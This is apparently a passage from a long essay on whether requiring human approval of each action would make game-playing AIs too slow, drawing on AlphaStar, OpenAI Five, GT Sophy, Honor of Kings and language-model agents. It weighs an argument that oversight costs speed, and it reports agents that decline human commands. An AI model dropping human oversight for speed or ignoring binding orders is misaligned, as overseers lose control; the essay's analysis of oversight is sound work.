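OpenAI Five's reaction time was about 200 milliseconds when it lost at The International and 217 milliseconds when it beat OG, so faster reactions cannot explain the improvement. OpenAI credits eight times as much training, but it also enlarged the network from about 44 million to 157 million parameters days after The International, and later let the network decide when to spend gold to revive a dead hero immediately.

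OpenAI Five also chose its own heroes against OG, whereas a third party had chosen the lineups at The International. That probably helped, but it isn't the whole explanation, because the system won three games against professionals in October 2018 and January 2019 using the lineups from The International. But those opponents may have been weaker than paiN or the Chinese stars.

Matches between versions of the system allow a comparison that does not depend on different human opponents. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the one that had played at The International. OpenAI warns that this figure favours the newer version, because the older one had not trained on the rules used in these games. In a later, fairer experiment, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch for two months with the final rules and network design, and it won more than 98% of its games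 against the final OpenAI Five. Two agents with the same built-in delay can therefore differ greatly in skill.

Some of that skill may come from better aim or timing rather than better strategy, but these don't explain how the system's style changed. Early versions forced big fights and could not recover if the enemy avoided them. The final version pressed its advantage when ahead, but avoided fights and gathered gold when behind. Berner and colleagues based this description on comments from human players and admit that playing style is hard to analyse rigorously. Still, it fits the results, since OpenAI Five had earlier lost games despite winning fights, and by 2019 it was winning games as well.

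Better strategy probably explains why OpenAI Five lost in 2018 and won in 2019, but the system may have needed its quick reactions too. OG never played a version with the 2019 strategy and a one-second delay, so we don't know how much the delay would have hurt its play. It would have made almost no difference to choosing heroes, which happened before the game began, and probably would have hurt most in team fights, where a hero that waited a second to cast a spell might already be dead.

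## What counts as a mechanical advantage, and when it matters

People who complained about the speed of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had several advantages in mind, and a human supervisor would remove only some of them. Waiting for approval makes an AI slower, for example, but it doesn't make its clicks less accurate. A match is therefore evidence about human oversight only if we know which advantage decided it.

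### Five kinds of advantage

A mechanical advantage lies in carrying out actions rather than choosing them. The arguments over the two systems involved five kinds.

| Advantage | Example | If a person approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | AlphaStar gives 50 orders in five seconds | Mostly lost, because the person can approve only a few |
| Reaction time | OpenAI Five answers a spell in 217 ms | Lost |
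| Precision | AlphaStar selects the right Stalker in a crowd | Kept, unless the target moves during the wait |
| Breadth of view | AlphaStar follows fights on three sides at once | Partly kept, because the AI still sees everything but the person checks one proposal at a time |
| Coordination | Five heroes strike at the same moment | Kept if one approval covers the whole attack |

An AI's precision can make a match unfair even if the AI acts no faster than a person. Suppose a person gives 25 orders in five seconds and hits the intended unit 80% of the time, so 20 orders work. An AI that gives 25 orders in the same time and never misses has five more that work. If those five decide the match, the person can fairly complain, but the AI didn't win by acting faster, so its win isn't evidence that an AI would lose if it waited for a person.

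People can have mechanical advantages too. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) compare their racing AI, GT Sophy, with human players of the driving game Gran Turismo. GT Sophy had the exact position of every nearby car, including those behind it. But it adjusted the steering and pedals only ten times a second, while expert players' equipment registers their movements 60 times a second. Human players could also change gear and adjust the traction control, which GT Sophy could not.

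### Execution and judgement

Some advantages are hard to classify as mechanical or not. Suppose a player has forty Stalkers in a battle and time to withdraw one. The most damaged Stalker may be the wrong choice, because it might already be out of enemy range or too close to death to save, while a healthier one is about to be hit by three Immortals. AlphaStar's network chooses an action in about 50 milliseconds. A professional might pick the same Stalker but take two seconds to find it, and it would be dead by then.

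A professional who saves fewer Stalkers than AlphaStar may have slow hands, think slowly or choose badly, and an experimenter could tell these apart by changing the game. If the game paused for each choice and the professional then saved the same Stalkers as AlphaStar, the professional's judgement would be as good as AlphaStar's but slower. If the game kept running and a program carried out each choice instantly, any improvement would come from the time saved on using the mouse.

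A supervisor who only has to press a button spends almost all of the delay thinking. Slow thinking therefore adds more to the delay from oversight than slow hand movements do, although AlphaStar's critics talked mostly about clicking.

Good judgement includes knowing which plans one can carry out. AlphaStar beat MaNa's Immortals with an army of Stalkers, which normally lose to Immortals. Building that army would probably have been a mistake for a person, because the plan works only with perfect unit control, but it was a good decision for AlphaStar, which could carry it out.

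Suppose an army of Stalkers wins 80% of games with perfect control and 30% with human control, while a mixed army wins 55% with either kind of control. If a supervisor has to approve every order, the delay might reduce the AI's control to the human level. An AI that keeps building Stalkers would then drop from 80% to 30%, a speed penalty of 50 percentage points. An AI trained with the delay could learn to build the mixed army and would drop only to 55%, a penalty of 25 points.

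Adding an approval step to a finished system carries a larger penalty than training a system for supervision from the start. Experiments that slow an agent down can therefore produce very different results depending on whether researchers retrain the agent.

### What should a fair match test?

AlphaStar's critics thought winning by speed was weak evidence of intelligence. *At Human Speed* makes the same complaint about game-playing agents in general, and proposes giving them human reaction times so that matches compare how well people and machines process information. The limit is meant to remove a confounding factor, not to be kind to the human player. But the critics can go too far. Older StarCraft programs were much faster than AlphaStar and still lost to professionals, so winning by speed also takes some judgement.

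A former semi-professional StarCraft player, who had held a Grandmaster ranking and worked as a coach, replied to Korzekwa that the whole debate over actions per minute rested on a misunderstanding of the game. The player argued that deciding fast is itself the skill. A beginner takes seconds to work out the next move, while a professional, after years of practice, knows it almost at once. Professionals click much faster when nothing depends on it, as MaNa did early in his games, so hand speed can't be what limits them in a fight. The player compared AlphaStar to a chess program that wins at speed chess because it finds good moves sooner, not because it moves the pieces faster.

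The point about hands is only partly convincing, because switching between two groups of units with familiar keys is easier than clicking on one moving Stalker in a crowd. MaNa's fastest clicking therefore doesn't show how fast he could have aimed. The chess comparison is also incomplete. Chess programs beat people who have hours to think, which shows that their moves are better as well as quicker, but StarCraft has no slow version in which AlphaStar could be tested the same way.

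But if the player is right, human oversight is a bigger disadvantage. A supervisor hardly uses their hands, and better equipment can make up for slow ones, but no equipment lets a supervisor judge a proposal as fast as the AI can make it.

Others cared less about fairness than about interesting play. One commenter suggested that limits should push an AI into varied strategies worth watching and studying, even if no person plays under the same limits. The commenter proposed a single limit, a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds on every action. With that delay, perfect clicks would lose much of their value because the target might have moved, and the AI would have to plan further ahead.

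*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) offers some support for this idea. The researchers trained agents to play Footsies, a very simple fighting game, with an adjustable delay between choosing an action and carrying it out. The agents learned to do little except react when there was no delay, while a long delay made their play almost random because they could no longer tell what the opponent would be doing when their action took effect.

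In one comparison, agents trained with a 200-millisecond delay won almost every game against an opponent that never moved. Agents with no delay failed badly against it because they had learned to wait for an attack. They did better than the delayed agents against an opponent that moved at random, so the delay weakened play in some ways. The experiment used no human opponents, and a motionless opponent is an odd test of interesting play.

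Limits on action rate may also fail to produce varied play. The strategy game Generals.io allows each player one move per turn, so no one can win by acting faster. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports that an early version of the agent always settled on the same very aggressive style. It reached the top 100 players, but people who knew how to defend could beat it. Its play became more varied after the developer added rewards for gaining land, soldiers and castles, and trained it against several older versions.

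A fourth group saw no reason to hide an AI's speed. One commenter pointed out that people are slow and make mistakes outside games too, so a machine's speed and accuracy could also make it dangerous there. Developers who only want to win have little reason to accept a limit. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee that have no added delay, because the aim was to build the strongest possible player and a delay would have weakened it.

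### Two readings of a fast win

These disagreements arise partly because people are asking different questions. To test whether an AI or a human makes better decisions, an experimenter should limit the AI as closely as possible to what people can do, because a player with worse plans can win by carrying them out faster.

If we want to measure what an AI would lose by having a person approve its actions, superhuman speed is the effect we are studying. Limiting the AI to human speed removes part of that effect before the experiment begins.

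Suppose an AI wins 95% of its games against a certain opponent at full speed, 75% when limited to human speed, and 60% when every action waits for a person. Waiting for a person lowers the win rate by 15 percentage points compared with human speed and by 35 points compared with full speed. The 15-point figure is the right one in a contest where everyone has to obey the speed limit, and the 35-point figure applies when a rival can run the same AI at full speed.

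The main results look different under the two questions:

| Result | Who decided better? | What would approval of each action have cost? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's ten wins in December 2018 | Unclear, because it also had much better unit control | Probably a lot in battles, though no one measured it |
| AlphaStar's Grandmaster ratings in 2019 | AlphaStar decided well, with fewer mechanical advantages | Unclear, because the limits had already removed some of its speed |
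| MaNa's win in the live game | MaNa, at least in handling the raid | Little during the raid, and a supervisor might have corrected the mistake |
| OpenAI Five's improvement from 2018 to 2019 | Its decisions improved while its reaction time stayed about the same | Unknown, because no one tested a delay of a second or more |

The Generals.io agent mainly helps clarify what counts as a mechanical advantage. It won 199 games and lost 70 against the game's two best human players. Everyone had the same number of moves, so the agent couldn't win by issuing more orders, but it may still have benefited from choosing its moves faster within each turn.

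The speed argument is that an AI can win by acting faster than people, even if it plans no better. Saying that AlphaStar "only clicked faster" is a good reply to anyone who thinks it outwitted its opponents, but it does not rebut the speed argument. If AlphaStar won only because of its speed, making it wait for a person could have turned its wins into losses.

DeepMind's explanation of the December matches would weaken the speed argument more than the critics' explanation would. If AlphaStar won through a better economy and better strategy, most of its advantage came from decisions that could have waited a few seconds. Waiting for human approval would then seem to sacrifice little of that advantage, whereas it would seem to sacrifice much of it if the critics are right.

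Even if critics are right that AlphaStar had a mechanical advantage, keeping humans in the loop may not make an AI too slow. Part of the advantage they criticized was precision, which suffers much less from a delay than quick reactions do. A supervisor could also approve a plan and let the AI control the units without approving each action.

### Slowing the agents in Quake III

In several other games, researchers have tried to find out how much speed matters by slowing the agents down. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to base. The agents saw only the picture on the screen,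 not the whole map, and acted through a simulated gamepad. Each game used a new map.

Two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per five-minute game than two people. At close range, the agents had a large mechanical advantage. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tagging attempts succeeded, compared with 48% for people. People were better at long range, perhaps because they had a sharper picture and finer control. Long-range tags made up 17% of people's tags but only 0.5% of the agents'.

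The researchers then reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level. The agents won less often than before, but still more often than people. The test may exaggerate how much they needed excellent aim, because they had learned to play with it and weren't retrained after losing it.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) later trained *Capture the Flag* agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. If that delay simply added to the earlier reaction time, the agents would have responded in about 525 milliseconds, close to the human figure. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags, so their advantage seems to have come more from where they went and what they did there than from faster tagging.

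Testers who tried to find weaknesses in the agents with the delay won 30% of games. In the 2018 experiment, two professional game testers won 25% against agents without the delay, after practicing for twelve hours and while free to talk to each other. If the two tests were comparable, the delay raised the testers' win rate by only about five percentage points, but a supervisor who took a full second would add nearly four times as much delay.

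### Delays and action rates in Gran Turismo

GT Sophy normally reacts in 23 to 30 milliseconds, while professional athletes are often said to need 200 to 250. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds and timed it driving alone on Lago Maggiore, the only one of their three tracks where the best human times came close to its own. It beat the best human lap time with every delay.

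A delay is much easier to handle when driving alone. The track is fixed, and GT Sophy receives a map of about the next six seconds of it, so it can plan for where the car will be when its action takes effect. At 200 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 14 metres during a 250-millisecond delay. A rival who brakes unexpectedly is harder to predict, and the researchers tested the delays only in time trials, where the car drives alone.

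Fast reactions alone were not enough for GT Sophy to win races. In July 2021, a team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. It won the October rematch 104 to 52, after the researchers had enlarged the network and improved its training. GT Sophy reacted far faster than people both times, so its reaction time can't explain why the result changed.

It also made some poor decisions that didn't need to be made quickly. On a straight, it often overtook at the first opportunity, even when this left the opponent enough room to pass it again. It fought to overtake drivers who were about to serve a penalty instead of waiting for them to slow down.

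People could also learn from some of GT Sophy's better decisions. Valerio Gallo, a champion player, drove his best lap of the July time trial in 114.466 seconds, against GT Sophy's 114.249. After seeing the AI's route, he improved to 114.181. Practice may explain part of this, but two other champions, Emily Jones and Igor Fraga, also said that GT Sophy showed them new ways to take corners. If people can copy an advantage with their own hands, it came at least partly from judgement.

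Researchers tested a racing-game agent at rates from 5 to 60 actions a second and found no substantial gain above 10. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) let agents in the fighting game Street Fighter II choose how long to hold each action, and most did best with long holds. These results don't carry over directly to StarCraft, because those agents each controlled one car or fighter, while a StarCraft player has dozens of units that may each need a different order.

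### Delay in Super Smash Bros. Melee

Delay did more harm in Melee, where two fighters must constantly respond to each other. The agents in *At Human Speed* played against "Professor Pro", then the best player in the United Kingdom and ranked 41st in the world.

| Agent | Added delay | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 200 ms | 0 | 6 |
| Predicts the game ahead | 200 ms | 3 | 5 |
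| Predicts the game ahead | 233 ms | 2 | 5 |

Earlier agents that reacted in 33 milliseconds had already beaten professionals, so a delay close to human reaction time seems to have weakened these agents considerably. Predicting the state of the game recovered some of the lost strength, even though the predicting agent trained for only three days and the agent with the same delay but no prediction trained for seven. But the number of games is small. An agent that wins a third of its games would lose six in a row about 9% of the time.

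Prediction also takes computing time, and the researchers found that an agent predicting through a 300-millisecond delay could not run fast enough to play in real time. Faster computers would help, but a longer delay also gives the opponent more time to do something unexpected.

In the newest Melee results, Janati and colleagues matched their smaller agent, which has no added delay, against 14 versions of Slippi-AI, an earlier AI whose actions took effect 350 or 400 milliseconds late. With both sides playing the same character, the smaller agent won 240 of 244 games. These results seem at first to show a large advantage for speed.

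Other results from the same project suggest that speed was not the main reason. The smaller agent also had no delay at an earlier stage of training, yet it lost all 34 games against Slippi-AI's Grandmaster version. After further training, it won 24 out of 24 against that version, though in games with more characters. A larger agent, also without a delay, won only 149 of the 244 games. The smaller agent also won all 68 games against a version of Slippi-AI with no delay, so it could win easily without a reaction-time advantage.

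The researchers say they have not isolated the effect of the delay. They could do so by retraining their best agent with a 350-millisecond delay and repeating the matches.

The longest delay in any of these tests against opponents was 400 milliseconds, well short of the second a supervisor might take to think. Footsies illustrates how a one-second delay would affect a fighting game. The game runs at 60 frames a second, and even its slowest-starting attack takes only 11 frames, or about 183 milliseconds, before it can hit. A defender with a 200-millisecond delay therefore can't react to any attack in time to block it. The defender can still punish an attack that misses, because the attacker needs up to 47 frames, or 783 milliseconds, to recover. With a one-second delay, the defender can't do that either and has to predict every attack.

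## People directing fast AI in games

In theory, approving plans instead of single actions removes almost all of the delay. Under premise 4 of the speed argument, this doesn't help, because a person who moves to slower decisions loses the benefit of oversight. Several research groups have built shared control systems, in which a person sets a plan that lasts for seconds or minutes and an AI carries it out by choosing actions in fractions of a second.

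### Twenty-second plans in Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game, the same genre as Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's crystal in games of 10 to 20 minutes. Tencent's agents already controlled single heroes better than the top 1% of players, but they could not take orders from a teammate until *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to give them.

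Players in this game can drag a signal onto a small map, for example to call teammates to a dragon. The system turns each signal into a "meta-command" with a place (one of 144 squares), something to do there and a time limit. The researchers set the limit at 20 seconds because people finish about 80% of such plans in that time.

Each agent uses three networks. The first, trained on recordings of top players, proposes commands. The second chooses the hero's individual actions, and its training rewarded both playing well and approaching the commanded location. The third estimates the value of every available command, including the person's, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even when an agent accepts a person's command, it uses only the location and chooses what to do there.

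Each command covers 300 of the agent's time steps. The agents normally respond in 193 milliseconds, but the researchers slowed them to 320 milliseconds for the tests with people, to match strong players. The hero keeps dodging and attacking at that speed while a person decides where to send it next.

The researchers recruited 30 experienced players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each played a hero alongside agents, without knowing which kind of agent they had, against five agents that never communicated. The mixed teams won these shares of their games:

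| Agents on the mixed team | One top-30% player | One top-1% player | Two top-1% players | Three top-1% players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore people's commands | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Pick among commands at random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Pick the most valuable command | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

With one top player, agents that weighed commands won 12 percentage points more often than agents that ignored them. The agents that weighed commands also sent commands to their human teammates, so some of the gain may have come from people following those.

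The best mixed team won 54% of its games, slightly more than the 50% expected if five agents that ignore commands played an identical team. Without a person, five agents that exchanged commands with each other won 57.8% of their games against WuKong, an earlier Tencent agent about as strong as the opponent in the table. The difference between 54% and 57.8% is small, and it may not be due to the person alone, because in the tests with people the researchers also slowed the agents and stopped them from sending commands to each other.

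The person also had to play a hero by hand. That probably explains much of the fall from 54% to 18% as more people joined, since each person replaced an agent that controlled its hero better. Isolating the effect of human plans would require comparing five agents playing on their own with the same five agents directed by a person who only sends commands.

The agents followed 73% of the top players' commands and 61% of the other players' commands. The agents' freedom to refuse seems to have helped, because agents that picked among commands at random did worse than agents that ignored people. In a separate test without people, Gao and colleagues increased the reward for carrying out commands until agents completed nearly all of them. The win rate dropped sharply, which they explain by noting that a poor command may get the hero killed.

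Obedience therefore has a drawback unrelated to speed. An agent that weighs each command and may decline it can be a good teammate, but the person isn't really supervising it. To supervise an agent, a person must be able to give at least some orders that it has to follow, such as a retreat. Binding orders might do little harm if the person gives them rarely and well, but the experiment didn't test this.

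### Talking to a StarCraft army

*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets players direct a StarCraft II army by talking to a language model. The player settles on a strategy with the model before the game and can ask for changes during it. In one example, a player wanted a "sky army", and the model suggested two kinds of flying unit. Once the player approves a change, the system adjusts a behaviour tree, a branching set of hand-written rules that turns the strategy into actions. The tree follows the old strategy until then, and the player can still give orders with the mouse and keyboard.

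Twelve people each played six games against a strong version of the game's built-in opponent, three with the system and three without. With four players at each level, every group played 12 games each way:

| Players | Won without help | Won with help |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (under 50 hours of play) | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Intermediate | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Experts (Grandmasters) | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

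The novices clearly benefited. The intermediate players won only two more games, which could be chance, and the experts had no room to improve. The experts also found the system less useful. Its average score for following their instructions was 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for novices.

The behaviour tree never played without a person, so the study doesn't show what the person contributed. The novices added nothing if the tree alone would have won five games in 12, and they made its results worse if it would have won ten.

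In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that an AI can improve a person's play without the pair being any better than the AI alone. Of the 84 groups of studies they classified, only seven evaluated how well people and AI complement each other.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written rules may perform worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning. *TacticCraft* (2025) describes a way to steer a trained StarCraft II agent in plain language, which could let a person direct a stronger army.

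*JEV-Star* divides the work similarly, but between two AI models. A fast model chooses each action, typically in 0.42 seconds, while the language model GPT-6 revises the plan about once per minute of game time. If the plan is to save for a second base, the system hides less important purchases from the fast model until there is enough money for the base. The plan also sets separate conditions for starting and ending an attack, so the army doesn't keep changing direction. If a new plan arrives late, the old one stays in force.

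The fast model alone never built a second base and failed to beat one of the easier built-in opponents within 20 minutes. The two models together won all four games against harder opponents that don't cheat, including two against the hardest of these. They lost their only game against a still harder opponent, which cheats by seeing more than a player normally can. The researchers had improved other parts of the system in the meantime, so planning may not fully explain the better results. Still, the combined system won with plans that changed only about once a minute, which is slow enough for a person to supply them.

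People seem willing to work at this level. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), participants searched a map with an AI teammate that they could command in several ways. They used a mode called "Priorities" more than 70% of the time. Most of them sent the teammate to search one half of the map while they searched the other.

### Playing beside OpenAI Five

At the April 2019 event where OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI also showed a match between two mixed teams, each with two people and copies of the network controlling the remaining heroes. OpenAI had assumed that playing with people would need dedicated training, but the copies had trained only with each other. Sheever, one of the players, said afterwards that an AI-controlled hero had given its life for her. Members of the public could also play alongside the system during its four days online.

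These games show that fast agents can play with people they never trained with, but provide little evidence about supervision, because the people controlled their own heroes and did not approve the copies' actions. Both teams in the match were also mixed, so the result can't show whether a mixed team is weaker than five copies.

A mixed team could also be weaker for reasons other than human slowness. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a game between teams of five characters with different abilities, such as healing or stunning. The researchers replaced one member of the best AI team with an agent trained by another method. The team did worse in 24 of 25 cases, by 0.8 to 7.2 points in a game where 20 points can win.

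Everyone in this game moves at the same time, once per turn, so the newcomers were not slower. They stood in different places from the agents they replaced, and the other four did not adjust. A team that includes a person may lose points for the same reason, so a poor result does not by itself show a speed penalty.

### Games that wait for the person

Many studies of human-AI teams cannot measure a speed penalty because the game pauses until the person acts. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026), 30 people played versions of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Ten of them each played with an AI, and the other 20 played in pairs with an AI. Each game lasted 400 steps, and the next step began only when every player had chosen an action, so someone who took ten seconds over each move got as many moves as someone who took half a second.

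This did not interfere with the study's purpose, which was to compare ways of training the machine. In one kitchen, the three-player teams scored 479 with the new method and 435 and 423 with two older ones. But the scores do not measure what the teams would have lost if the food had kept cooking while someone hesitated. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a person can take over one agent and replace its action at each step.

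Team size is another limitation. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviewed 53 papers describing experiments and found a strong preference for pairing one person with one AI, whereas a StarCraft supervisor might have to direct a hundred units.

The closest comparison between a mixed team and the same AI playing alone comes from Hawili and colleagues' game. It is turn-based, so it can show how much a person's judgement adds when there is no penalty for taking time to think. The game's lead developer, an expert player, controlled one character alongside four agents. This team won two of its three games, and its margins were all within the range that five agents had reached without the developer in 20 games from the same starting position. The developer neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt the team, but three games are too few to rule out a modest effect.

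The developer did not enjoy working with the agents and rated trust in them at 1 out of 7. The developer also reported a workload of 57.5 out of 100, compared with 22.5 when playing against the same kind of agents.

In those games against the agents, the developer controlled all five characters and won 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. Hawili and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The developer used 89% of the characters' strongest abilities within four turns of a teammate's, so the attacks reinforced each other. The AI team did this with 57% of them, about what chance would produce. Each agent decided separately when to strike, while the developer decided for the whole team at once.

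A full game took about an hour and could last at most 300 turns, so the developer had an average of at least 12 seconds per turn. That pace is too slow for a real-time game. But ordering everyone to attack takes only one decision, and a supervisor who gave only orders like this might supply the coordination these agents lacked while leaving the rest to them. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from three games played by the game's designer.

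An experimenter could separate the benefit of a person's judgement from the effect of delay by comparing games that pause while the person thinks with games that keep running. Suppose an AI wins 50% of its games alone, 60% when a person directs it with pauses, and 55% when a person directs it without them. The person's judgement adds ten percentage points, and the delay removes five. If the last figure were 45%, the person's judgement would still help, but the delay would outweigh the benefit. None of these studies ran all three conditions.

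### Computer-assisted chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing together, and its players have time to think. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program but chooses the moves. "Freestyle" tournaments later admitted people, programs and teams of both.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) counts eight freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Human-machine teams, known as centaurs, consistently finished first, although programs were already stronger than any person. Centaur players said part of their success came from knowing their program's strengths and weaknesses.

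In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern describes how the human share of the work shrank when people and programs played chess as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and people, some of them not even grandmasters, added a lot by choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. By then, people contributed mainly by preparing openings before the game.

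Gwern's date falls within the period when centaurs were still winning tournaments. Both accounts can be true, because a centaur could win a tournament even if human error decided many games between centaurs.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used chess simulations to study when a weaker partner helps. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" program chose whose move to play. The opponent was a version of Stockfish, another program. The score is the share of games won, with a draw counting as half a win.

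When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 alone. With a strong chess program as manager, the pair scored about 0.48 to 0.50. A manager that had only learned from experience which partner to trust in which positions scored 0.54, even though it never saw the moves the partners proposed. Knowing the partners therefore helped more than chess expertise, which fits what the centaur players had said.

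The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions and kept Maia the same. In the more unequal pairs, neither manager could improve on Leela alone. An idealised manager, which could simulate how the game would continue after each move, still gained by occasionally choosing Maia's move, so the difficulty was recognising when to do so. The experiment may understate what people could add, because a real person, unlike Maia, can also ask a program questions and investigate a position.

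The simulated partners had no time limit, and the weaker one still stopped helping. A person can therefore stop being useful either because they no longer have better ideas than the AI or because they have no time to use them. Having the person choose plans instead of single actions fixes only the second problem. Neither problem arose during MaNa's raid on AlphaStar, because spectators could see AlphaStar's mistake and had minutes to correct it. A better agent would make fewer such mistakes for a supervisor to catch.

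People disagree about how long humans will stay useful outside chess. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a forum post, relays Gwern's view that no combination of person and machine (a "centaur") will stay useful for more than ten years, because people will soon be only a liability. A commenter objected that games with limited options and full information don't represent all human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should then not have generalised from such games when they promoted centaurs. That is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection. StarCraft has hidden information and far more options than chess, so people might stay useful for longer there, though nobody has measured how long.

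Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that people and machines can also combine their abilities at different times. In one experiment they describe, four elite grandmasters studied ideas that researchers had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero, and afterwards performed better on their own. In the opening preparation that Gwern mentions, people instead contribute before the game and the machine plays it. Before a match, a StarCraft supervisor could likewise study an agent's past games, choose its strategy and set limits on what it may do. No opponent is attacking then, so the supervisor can take as long as needed.

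## Language-model agents and the cost of thinking time

The speed argument depends on an AI acting quickly once nobody has to approve its actions. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did, because they chose each action with a single pass through a fairly small network. AlphaStar's December 2018 version took about 50 milliseconds to choose an action. A language model that reasons before it acts can take seconds or minutes, so a person may be faster.

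### Why reasoning is slow

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Each token normally takes another pass through the network, and the model has to finish one before starting the next. Models that reason write out their working in the same way before they answer. If a model writes n tokens at a rate of κ tokens per second, the delay is

Δt = n / κ

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 tokens a second as a realistic rate. At that rate, a bare ten-token command takes about 0.16 seconds, while 1,500 tokens of reasoning take 23 seconds.

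One of their examples is Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, with a ten-second limit on each move. Reasoning from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash included the limit, but the model kept rechecking coordinates. It wrote 1,501 tokens in 12.52 seconds, almost twice the rate above, and still ran out of time.

### StarCraft II without the pause

Most tests of language models in games pause the game while the model thinks, which hides this delay. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) also tested models on StarCraft II without the pause in *Orak*, a set of tests covering 12 video games. The models played Protoss against the game's built-in Zerg opponent. They read a text summary of the game and gave five commands at a time from a list of 72, such as training a unit or attacking with the army. Each step took several rounds of writing because the model reviewed its last actions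 and made a plan before choosing new ones.

The researchers compared three models, and these are the shares of games each one won:

| Model | Average time per step | Hard, paused | Hard, running | Easy, paused | Easy, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 s | 75% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 s | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 s | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

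In ten minutes of play, GPT-4o could take about 22 steps and give 110 commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro could take only six steps and give 30 commands, each based on a view of the game that was more than a minute and a half old.

GPT-4o-mini was the fastest of the three models but lost the easy games that GPT-4o won, so speed was not the only thing that mattered. The test included only a few games for each model.

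A supervisor who took one second to approve each set of five commands would have lengthened GPT-4o's steps by less than 4%. GPT-4o was already far too slow at the hard level, so removing that supervisor would have helped little there.

### Trading accuracy for speed

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* describes a way to make a language model faster by doing some of its arithmetic less precisely. Storing numbers in 4 bits instead of 8 speeds up the calculation but can ruin the model's answers. The researchers therefore measured how much each layer's output changed when they ran that layer in 4 bits:

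ε = ‖A₁₆ − A₄‖ / ‖A₁₆‖

Here A₁₆ and A₄ are the layer's outputs at 16 bits and 4 bits. They switched the layers with the smallest ε to 4 bits and kept the rest at 8. Changing the share of 4-bit layers let them choose how much accuracy to give up for speed.

They tried this in the fighting game Street Fighter with a model of 3 billion parameters. Each version played against the same model at 16 bits, which took 349 milliseconds to respond:

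| Share of layers in 4 bits | Response time | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 80% |
| 40% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0% |

The researchers report that agents with a 20% shorter response time consistently beat slower ones, but the table only partly supports this. Going from 349 to 222 milliseconds clearly helped, while going from 222 to 200 added three wins in 40 games, which could be chance. Below 200 milliseconds, the model made worse choices, and the extra speed was useless because the game accepts only about one action every 200 milliseconds.

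If a supervisor approved each action with a 250-millisecond tap, the best version's response time would rise from 200 to 450 milliseconds. It would then be slower than the 16-bit model, which it beat in 80% of games without that delay. The speed argument against human approval looks strong here because these models are small enough to respond about as fast as a person.

Accuracy mattered more in the trading simulation. Several models received the same prices, and the simulated exchange gave better prices to those that responded sooner. A model with 14 billion parameters earned 26.5% in a day when it responded in 713 milliseconds and 17.2% when it took 1,302. A model half its size responded in 394 milliseconds but lost 12.9%. Making this smaller model faster increased its losses, because it made bad trades.

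The slowest version of the large model therefore still made a substantial profit. This result may understate the harm from delay, since the slowest version also calculated more precisely. The simulation used one day of prices for two stocks, and real trading firms compete over milliseconds.

### The models of 2026

Newer models play better when the game waits for them, but most still do badly when it doesn't. Tang and colleagues tested 12 models on 20 game tasks and 30 web tasks, such as bidding in an auction before it closes. The best completed 44% of the tasks in real time. For some models, the researchers also paused the clock during each response:

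| Model, at high reasoning effort | Completed with pauses | Completed in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 8% |

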